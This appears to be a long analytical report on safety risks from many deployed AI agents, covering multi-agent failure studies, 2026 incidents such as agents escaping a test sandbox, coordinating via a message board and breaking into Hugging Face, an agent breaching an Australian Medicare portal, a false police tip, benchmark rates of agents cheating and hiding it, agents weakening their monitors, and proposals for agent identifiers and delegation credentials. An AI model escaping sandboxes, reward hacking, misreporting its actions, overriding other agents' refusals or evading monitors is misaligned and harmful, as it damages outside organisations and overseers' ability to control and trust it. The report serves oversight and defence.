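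More capable agents should miscoordinate less, because most miscoordination comes from poor communication. Hammond and colleagues do not expect greater capability to reduce conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' incentives and could get worse. Making each agent serve its owner perfectly cannot solve either problem, because such an agent may still fight others over a resource or help raise prices. The remedies can also conflict, because a channel that helps agents coordinate can help them collude.

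Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, a lack of trust or credible commitments, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and weak security. They acknowledge that their report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of having many agents. It describes ways things can go wrong but gives little indication of how often they will.

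### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

Much of this evidence comes from simulations. For a more realistic test, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents used OpenClaw software, four with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a separate virtual computer, an email account and access to a chat server shared with people and other agents. The team did not limit the agents' use of tools and let them edit their own instructions.

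The paper describes eleven cases, most of which needed only one agent and a persuasive person. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. The same agent deleted its own memory files for someone posing as its owner. It also falsely reported that it had deleted a secret, when it had disabled its owner's local email program and left the secret in the online mailbox.

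Other cases depended on contact between agents. A researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages. Neither had a reason to stop, and they continued for at least nine days. By then they had used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. This cost little, but they had also begun designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and one had set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

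In another case, a researcher gained control of a document that one agent treated as its rules. The agent then shared the document with a second agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents can pass on weaknesses through the same channels they use to share useful skills.

Agents also used those channels to warn each other. When a researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents, one refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later told the other that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful. Agents also refused several attempts to make them spread malicious messages.

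When agents agreed, they had not always checked independently. Two agents correctly rejected an email that claimed someone had stolen their owner's accounts. Both then relied on the same allegedly stolen account to confirm that the owner was still in control. If the claim had been true, the thief could have used that account to give the same answer.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful company would allow. People also started most of the agents' actions. The study is good evidence that testing agents one at a time misses some failures, but its results cannot be used to predict how a large population of agents with restricted permissions would behave.

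### Safety in populations of agents

If some failures exist only between agents, it makes sense to monitor whole groups of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system, which the developer can then test and correct. The Google DeepMind researchers think AGI could instead emerge first from a group of more limited agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

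They argue that companies will use many cheaper specialists because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. These specialists have different skills and tools, and common standards let them find and hire each other, so a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. With enough such combinations, the group might match people in every area, even if no single member showed remarkable ability when tested.

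Such a change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better program for distributing the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters of agents that exchange a great deal of information over long periods. They also propose four layers of protection:

- rules for the markets in which agents trade, including separation from the open internet and from real financial systems;
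- minimum safety standards for each agent;
- monitoring of the whole network;
- regulation.

The researchers acknowledge that the layers would be strong together only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If the agents and their monitoring software ran on the same model, a single blind spot in that model could weaken several layers at once.

These proposals are hard to put into practice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents a design for governing economies of agents, but states that the design could not detect a patchwork AGI. The design monitors individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs, but does not analyse the network as a whole. Safety certification could also make agents slower and more expensive, which would give an advantage to competitors that skip it.

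Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network, not today's agents. Their hypothesis becomes less likely as single models improve, because specialists add less to a model that can do nearly everything. But there is reason to monitor populations of agents even if the hypothesis is wrong. The German petrol stations raised prices together using only simple programs, and an inspector who examined one station's program might have found nothing wrong.

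### Redundancy, data and time

Scale can also make agents safer. When many agents do similar work, one can take over if another fails, or check another's results. This works to the extent that their failures are independent, as the fraud example shows, so deployers have to design for redundancy rather than just add copies.

A large population of agents also reveals rare errors sooner. One agent might run for 14 years before making the serious error in the earlier example, while a million agents would make about 200 on the first day. If the developer learns of them, it can fix the fault for everyone. A gradual release keeps most of this benefit and reduces the harm. A thousand agents would produce the first such error after about five days on average, and the developer could fix the fault before releasing the other 999,000.

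*Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends a similar sequence of simulations, isolated tests, small pilots and then full deployment with monitoring. However, a pilot cannot reveal a fault that depends on a setting outside the pilot, or one that appears only when very many agents interact. It also depends on people recognising and reporting errors, which is difficult when it is unclear whether customers can follow individual runs, as with many products in the AI Agent Index.

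The argument about time is that society will adopt agents slowly enough to adjust to them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society. A hospital has to change its procedures, contracts and training before agents can do much of its work. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing this process can give society useful time, though they oppose preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

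Slow organisational change may delay safeguards as well as the adoption of agents. An organisation can start a thousand more instances in a moment, but training staff to supervise them can take months. The "deployment overhang" that Anthropic describes could also shrink faster than staff can be trained. Tomašev and colleagues argue that if connecting agents remains expensive, networks will stay sparse and the risks will develop slowly. If common standards make connecting them almost free, the number of connections could grow faster than the protections around them.

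The pace of adoption also differs between sectors. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure, such as power and water services, is already outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. This conclusion covers AI in general, not only agents, but it is a serious objection to relying on slow adoption because failures in these services could affect many people at once.

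Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want a broad set of defences in addition to slow adoption. They call for more attention to resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, which they consider the most neglected of these defences. Resilience may now be attracting more money. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". For the hospital, resilience could be as simple as a two-week reserve of gloves and a member of staff who can still order by telephone. Both would help if all 1,000 agents failed at once, whatever the cause.

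## What has gone wrong so far, and which controls failed?

The best-documented failures of AI agents date from 2026, and most happened while AI companies were testing their own models. The agents typically had a legitimate task and more access than it required. Companies often discovered the failures only weeks later, when they searched old records, and two public bodies did not find out for almost three months. Permissions, monitoring, shutdown and notifying the people affected each failed in at least one case.

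### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. The company meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only internally.

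Many agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI provided a server for installing software, and the agents used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. One agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the rest. Agents then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

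OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

- May 12: an agent left the first message for other agents on the software server.
- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how much the agents were communicating.
- July 4 to 8: heavy agent activity crashed the server. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.
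- July 11 and 12: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- July 19: an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual use of credentials, and staff began stopping the tests. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- July 20 and 21: OpenAI connected the two events, notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public.

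Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. It detected and contained the attack itself, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026). Its first announcement did not identify OpenAI as the source, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI later found that the agents had affected more outside services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

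Permissions failed because the software server could reach the internet and the agents could use it to get online. The early July repair closed some routes but did not address why the agents were looking for them. Shutdown came late and was incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that on July 19, a different model in a separate test found key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Access that one agent had gained could therefore remain after its run ended.

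Monitoring failed because OpenAI did not run it on these tests, although it already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they work. A better monitor would not have fixed the failure in late May, when people saw the behaviour but the information did not reach those who needed it.

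The agents also approved each other's actions without human approval. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that the task did not cover outside companies. It carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Feng and colleagues' scale allows for one AI system to approve another's actions, but here nobody had designed that arrangement. Other agents in the same tests declined to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the group continued despite the refusals.

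Much of the pressure came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the correct flag but believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it. It did not, so breaking into another company's systems did not raise their scores. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task looks impossible.

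### The Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, on June 19, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Like the models in the ExploitGym tests, it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

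OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The agent had read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server.

Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after that, by emailing an inbox that receives security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email about a day and a half later and needed four more days to confirm the flaw. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the Prime Minister's office learning of it, and the government for the rest.

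Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

It is harder to say which limit on the agent's permissions would have prevented this. An agent that researches medical spending needs to visit health agencies' websites, and it can use the same connection to read a page or attack it. Blocking internet access would have made the task impossible. Limiting the agent to ordinary page requests might have worked, as might monitoring what it sent. Shutting the agent down could not have helped, because the run had ended weeks before anyone looked at it.

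### Claude on police and government websites

Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or payment, and getting around limits on the model's own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the impact minimal.

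In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), said it had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

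The police first heard of the tip on October 7, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable. The website's spam filter, which did not depend on Anthropic, was the only control that worked.

Anthropic describes most of the cases in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits that description poorly because the list of forbidden actions did not cover it, so there was no restriction to work around. No such list can be complete when an agent visits random websites. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, but it would also have ruled out some of the behaviour the test was meant to explore. By the time it published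 the report, Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such actions.

More serious cases had occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left Claude connected to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model had read, written and done. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other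 incidents as severe.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by the end of July had not detected the activity either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the fourth incident, nobody stopped the agent, and its session ended only when it had used up its computing budget, as SecurityWeek reported.

The false instructions explain only part of the behaviour. In the fourth incident, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

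The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, found comparable behaviour when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the model to stay off the internet and could not establish when the model understood that its actions were real.

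### Cases outside the laboratories

Ordinary users and companies have had failures too, though fewer are well documented. In an early case, in July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin publicly reported that a coding agent from the American company Replit had deleted his live database while he was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He discovered the loss himself and recovered the records. His instruction was an approval gate with no technical enforcement, so the agent was able to delete the database without his permission. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which is the kind of enforced limit that IMDA recommends.

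Anthropic's review of agents' misbehaviour describes a later case in which an agent running on OpenClaw published an article attacking a software project's maintainer, who had rejected its work. The target of such an attack sees it at once but may not know who runs the agent or whom to ask to stop it. In the earlier cases, the laboratories controlled their agents but did not know what the agents had done.

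### How often agents cheat in tests

The reported incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable runs went well, but tests can provide one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works in 11 software environments and repeats every version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

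| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Results for one developer's products range nearly as widely as results across the whole test. A deployer that chooses a supplier by reputation and picks that supplier's cheapest model could get a very different agent from the one it expected.

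Other tests found much higher rates of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when the models were not warned against it. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. These figures use different denominators and cover different models, but much of the gap probably comes from how closely the auditors looked. A low published rate can therefore mean either that the agents behaved well or that the audit was shallow.

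Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduce cheating. The strictest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings than without them. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. When AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

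These tests mostly examine agents one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. In the first round, before they had any work to see, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This resembles the Hugging Face case, where agents took up goals from a message board. A cheating rate measured on isolated agents could therefore be far too low for a group.

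### From test rates to deployed use

A company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 tasks a day like those in Gray Swan's test should expect about 80 cases of cheating a day, compared with about 6,280 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But testers choose situations in which cheating is possible and tempting, whereas much office work offers no shortcut worth taking. The rates are good evidence for preferring one model to another on similar tasks, but they don't reliably predict how often either will misbehave at a particular company.

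Deployed agents also have safeguards that many test agents lack. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Customers who build agents directly on the model with different software may not get the same protection.

Anthropic's monitoring allows a rare comparison between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports destructive actions in 18–25% of cases in one demanding coding test. In the outputs that Anthropic monitored, the model circumvented restrictions less than 0.01% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because they measure different behaviour and a single test run can contain many outputs. The monitored rate also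 includes only the cases that the monitor detected. If each of the 200 million daily actions in the earlier example counted as one output, a rate below 0.01% could still mean up to 20,000 circumvented restrictions a day.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that even a low rate of cheating on minor tasks predicts worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. Vaid's experiments support the narrower claim that cheating can carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of others' work, against 32% of agents that had seen none. The experiments did not raise the stakes of the new problem.

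### Who publishes incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the software monitoring them.

The incident count reflects how thoroughly OpenAI searches and how openly it reports more than how its agents compare with other companies'. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of runs, and Anthropic needed 481 million transcripts to be reasonably sure that it had missed nothing serious. A developer that does not search, or does not disclose what it finds, will report no incidents. Ordinary deployers rarely have such records or the staff to read them, and reporting schemes do not yet make up for this.

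The sample is therefore skewed in two directions. It leaves out an unknown number of failures at companies that never noticed or disclosed them. It also contains many cybersecurity tests, in which developers tell agents to attack something and switch off the usual safeguards. For that reason, Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The Medicare breach and the false police tip weaken this argument because both agents had harmless tasks, although they were also running inside laboratories. The published cases show that agents can do these things and that controls can miss them for months, but not how often this happens.

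| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the affected party knew | Controls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | The user | He discovered it himself | Permissions |
| Fourth Claude cyber incident, January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | At least seven months | Permissions, monitoring, shutdown, notification |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, by August 12 | 84 days | Permissions, monitoring, notification |
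| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | About five days at most | Permissions, monitoring, shutdown, notification |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 81 days | Permissions, monitoring, notification |

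## How can others tell which agent acted, and for whom?

An agent identifier is a label that others can check to see which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. With it, a supplier can confirm who placed an order, a hospital can trace a mistake to a specific agent on a specific night, and a stop order can specify which agent to stop.

Established login technology handles one agent acting for one user inside one company. It works less well for agents that start other agents or deal with strangers, and most of the newer proposals depend on operators who want to be identified.

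### Identifiers for single instances

Much of the current work builds on a 2024 paper in which Chan wrote that designers of identifiers must decide which of an agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. A label that just reads "AI" shows people that they are not dealing with a human, but it can't be used to trace an order to a particular agent. Chan also proposed an "agent card", a record linked to the identifier that could list test results for the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the developer, deployer and user. If people reported a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

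*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to single instances. It compares an instance's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's incident and maintenance history. The identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. The unique part matters because two instances of the same product can behave differently, for example if one has read a webpage containing malicious instructions.

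In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and floods several online services with bad requests. Each service can block it, but the agent can move on to new ones. If every service sees the same identifier, the deployer receives several complaints about one instance and knows which one to stop. In another scenario, a user's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police might be able to trace the agent and user through internet addresses, so identifiers would mainly save time.

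If Anthropic's software had attached an identifier to the false homicide tip, the Philadelphia police could have contacted the company when the tip arrived in July 2026, instead of hearing about it in October. It is less clear that an identifier would have helped with that year's break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, and checking those credentials would have pointed to the victims.

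### Delegated authority, step by step

An identifier does not prove that anyone authorised the agent. The agent also needs a delegation credential, which is a signed, limited and expiring proof that a named person or body allowed it to do certain things. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) bases these credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The signer creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

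For the hospital, the process would run as follows.

1. The purchasing manager logs in to the hospital's identity provider, the service that checks staff accounts. It issues a signed token that identifies her.
2. She registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and possibly a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and lists what the agent may do and until when.
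4. The agent presents these credentials to the supplier with its order. It never needs her password.
5. The supplier checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches this manager and this agent, and compares the order with the permitted scope.
6. The delegation token expires at the set time, unless the manager cancels it sooner.

An agent that uses the manager's password skips all this, and the supplier sees only her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard, calls this impersonation. Under true delegation, the token that reaches the supplier names both the manager and the agent. The logs can then show who authorised an order and which agent placed it, which matters if the manager says she never approved it.

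*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let them inherit a person's credentials. When several agents share a key, the log cannot show which one acted.

Credentials can also show a service what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine website with basic credentials. The website treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records. The doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the records. If the credential had listed the limitation, the website could have asked for a human to review the video.

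A valid credential does not guarantee good behaviour, since an attacker can slip new instructions to an agent without changing its credentials, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. Credentials also cannot always show whom an agent acts for. In a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South finds no popular protocol for an agent that serves a team, such as one in a shared chat channel whose members have different access rights.

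### A chain of two delegations

When the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to compare glove prices, it passes on part of its authority. Their credentials might look like this.

| | Manager to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read stock levels, request prices, place orders | Request prices |
| Limits | Approved suppliers, 5,000 dollars per order | Surgical gloves, three suppliers |
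| Valid for | Eight hours | Ten minutes |
| Parties named | Manager and purchasing agent | Manager, purchasing agent and sub-agent |

Suppose hidden text on one supplier's website causes the sub-agent to try to order 10,000 boxes from another supplier. The second supplier should refuse, because the sub-agent's credential does not cover orders, even though the purchasing agent's does.

The supplier has to check the whole chain back to the manager. If it checked only the last credential, anyone could start an agent, issue it a credential and present it as the hospital's. South and colleagues describe a similar risk in insurance, where a malicious agent could pose as a hospital's and submit fraudulent claims. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires services to validate the full chain and forbids delegators from granting more authority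 than they have. It also recommends time limits and lets services cap the length of a chain.

The purchasing agent can get a credential for its sub-agent in two main ways. It can ask the hospital's authorisation server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place and makes cancellation easier, but every new sub-agent has to wait for the server. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder of a token create a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. That suits fast-changing groups of agents, but the copies may keep working after the manager withdraws her permission. For six sub-agents a night, the delay hardly matters and the hospital would do better with the server, but the choice is harder for a company that starts thousands of sub-agents a minute.

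When a chain of agents crosses from one organisation to another, the organisations may describe permissions differently. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should restate the request as a precise rule. If a project-management agent asks another company's accounting agent for payment data, the accounting agent might reply that it understands this as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent then approves that version, though either can miss a mistranslation, and both sides keep a record.

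All of this is more advanced in theory than in practice. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. A hospital could set up what is in the first column of the table with existing products, but it and its suppliers would probably need custom software for the second.

### Signed web requests

Many websites have no prior relationship with the agents that visit them. They usually recognise automated visitors by the name a program gives, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which many customers of a cloud company may share. Web Bot Auth is a proposed replacement based on RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current draft. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and at Google.

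The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The agent then signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, a creation time and an expiry time. On the first visit, the website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later visits, and can admit, slow down or block any request signed under that address.

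A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. It also does not distinguish between an operator's agents unless they use separate keys. Web Bot Auth can therefore help a website recognise a repeat visitor, but a supplier still needs a delegation credential to find out whom an agent is buying for.

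Its protection against copying also depends on what the operator chooses to sign. A minimal signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the request, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about one minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. For a purchase order, the agent should also sign a digest of the content (a short code calculated from it). Otherwise, someone handling the request in transit could change 90 boxes to 900 and the signature would still be valid.

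### Registers of agents

An identifier is more useful if people can look up what it refers to. Existing and proposed registers differ in what they record and who can search them.

| Register | What an entry holds | Who can query it |
|---|---|---|
| Company inventory | The agent's owner, attributes and group memberships | Normally the company's own administrators |
| China's proposed platform | Developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certification | Not specified in the guidelines |
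| Public Web Bot Auth card | Identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys | Any website |
| Chan's agent card | Model tests, tools, goals and the parties responsible | Depends on the reader's need; personal details only for a compelling reason |

Company inventories are the most developed. Many companies already use a standard called SCIM to create accounts for staff who join and delete the accounts of those who leave. South's paper describes a draft extension of SCIM to agents, which would let the hospital list its purchasing agent, name the manager as its owner and remove the agent's access everywhere when retiring it. Microsoft, Okta and other companies are developing products to discover, approve and audit agents. But these products do not work well together, and a supplier cannot search the hospital's inventory.

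China is considering a national register of agents. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) tells officials to "explore" a registration platform, which is weaker than requiring registration. The platform would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents and let agents declare their capabilities. The fields mentioned do not include an agent's user or current task, so an entry might show who built an agent but not whom it was acting for. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, interprets the plan as preparation for an internet where AI systems deal directly with one another.

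The public register in the table comes from *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Operators would write the cards describing their own agents. A website could check the keys on a card but would have to trust the operator about the agent's purpose.

A long register can also be nearly worthless if its entries can't be traced to anyone. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, adopted a method that let any program register automatically and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of entries with no link to a real developer or organisation. Accountability requires someone to verify the link between each entry and a person or company, which costs money and slows registration.

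### Short-lived sub-agents

The hospital's agent starts 180 sub-agents in 30 nights, and registering each one by hand would take longer than comparing the prices. Companies that run many programs have already solved part of this problem with SPIFFE, a system that checks a program as it runs and automatically gives it a certificate that soon expires. Otsuka and colleagues note that SPIFFE can tell thousands of simultaneous copies apart without enrolling each one. The hospital could therefore register one purchasing agent and have every temporary certificate refer back to it.

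This works well inside one organisation. But a supplier cannot inspect the hospital's computers, so it has little reason to trust a certificate based on what happens on them unless the two have agreed on a way to verify it.

Records linking agents to their sub-agents can also be missing. Chan wrote in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A company that runs both can often record the link, but *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that a user can break it by copying text from one instance into another. A recorded link is good evidence, but investigators cannot assume that an agent without a recorded parent started on its own.

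### Operators that do not want to be identified

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but an agent can ignore it. Agents that operate a browser are particularly hard to recognise because they click and type on the same pages as people. Some products in the AI Agent Index also imitate ordinary browser traffic.

Signatures do not solve this. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators, and an operator blocked by websites can start again under a new address. They also warn against treating a missing signature as a sign of bad intent, since most web requests are unsigned.

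The usual answer is to make identification worthwhile. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services could admit unidentified agents but limit how many requests they make. Services could require an identifier only where harm could be serious, such as for large payments or phone calls to people. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it.

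This is persuasive for commerce, where the other side can refuse what the agent requests. A supplier can decline to ship gloves to an unidentified buyer. It is much less persuasive for break-ins, since the agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal did not need permission. Identification requirements would mostly govern operators that already intend to follow the rules, and security measures would still have to deal with the rest.

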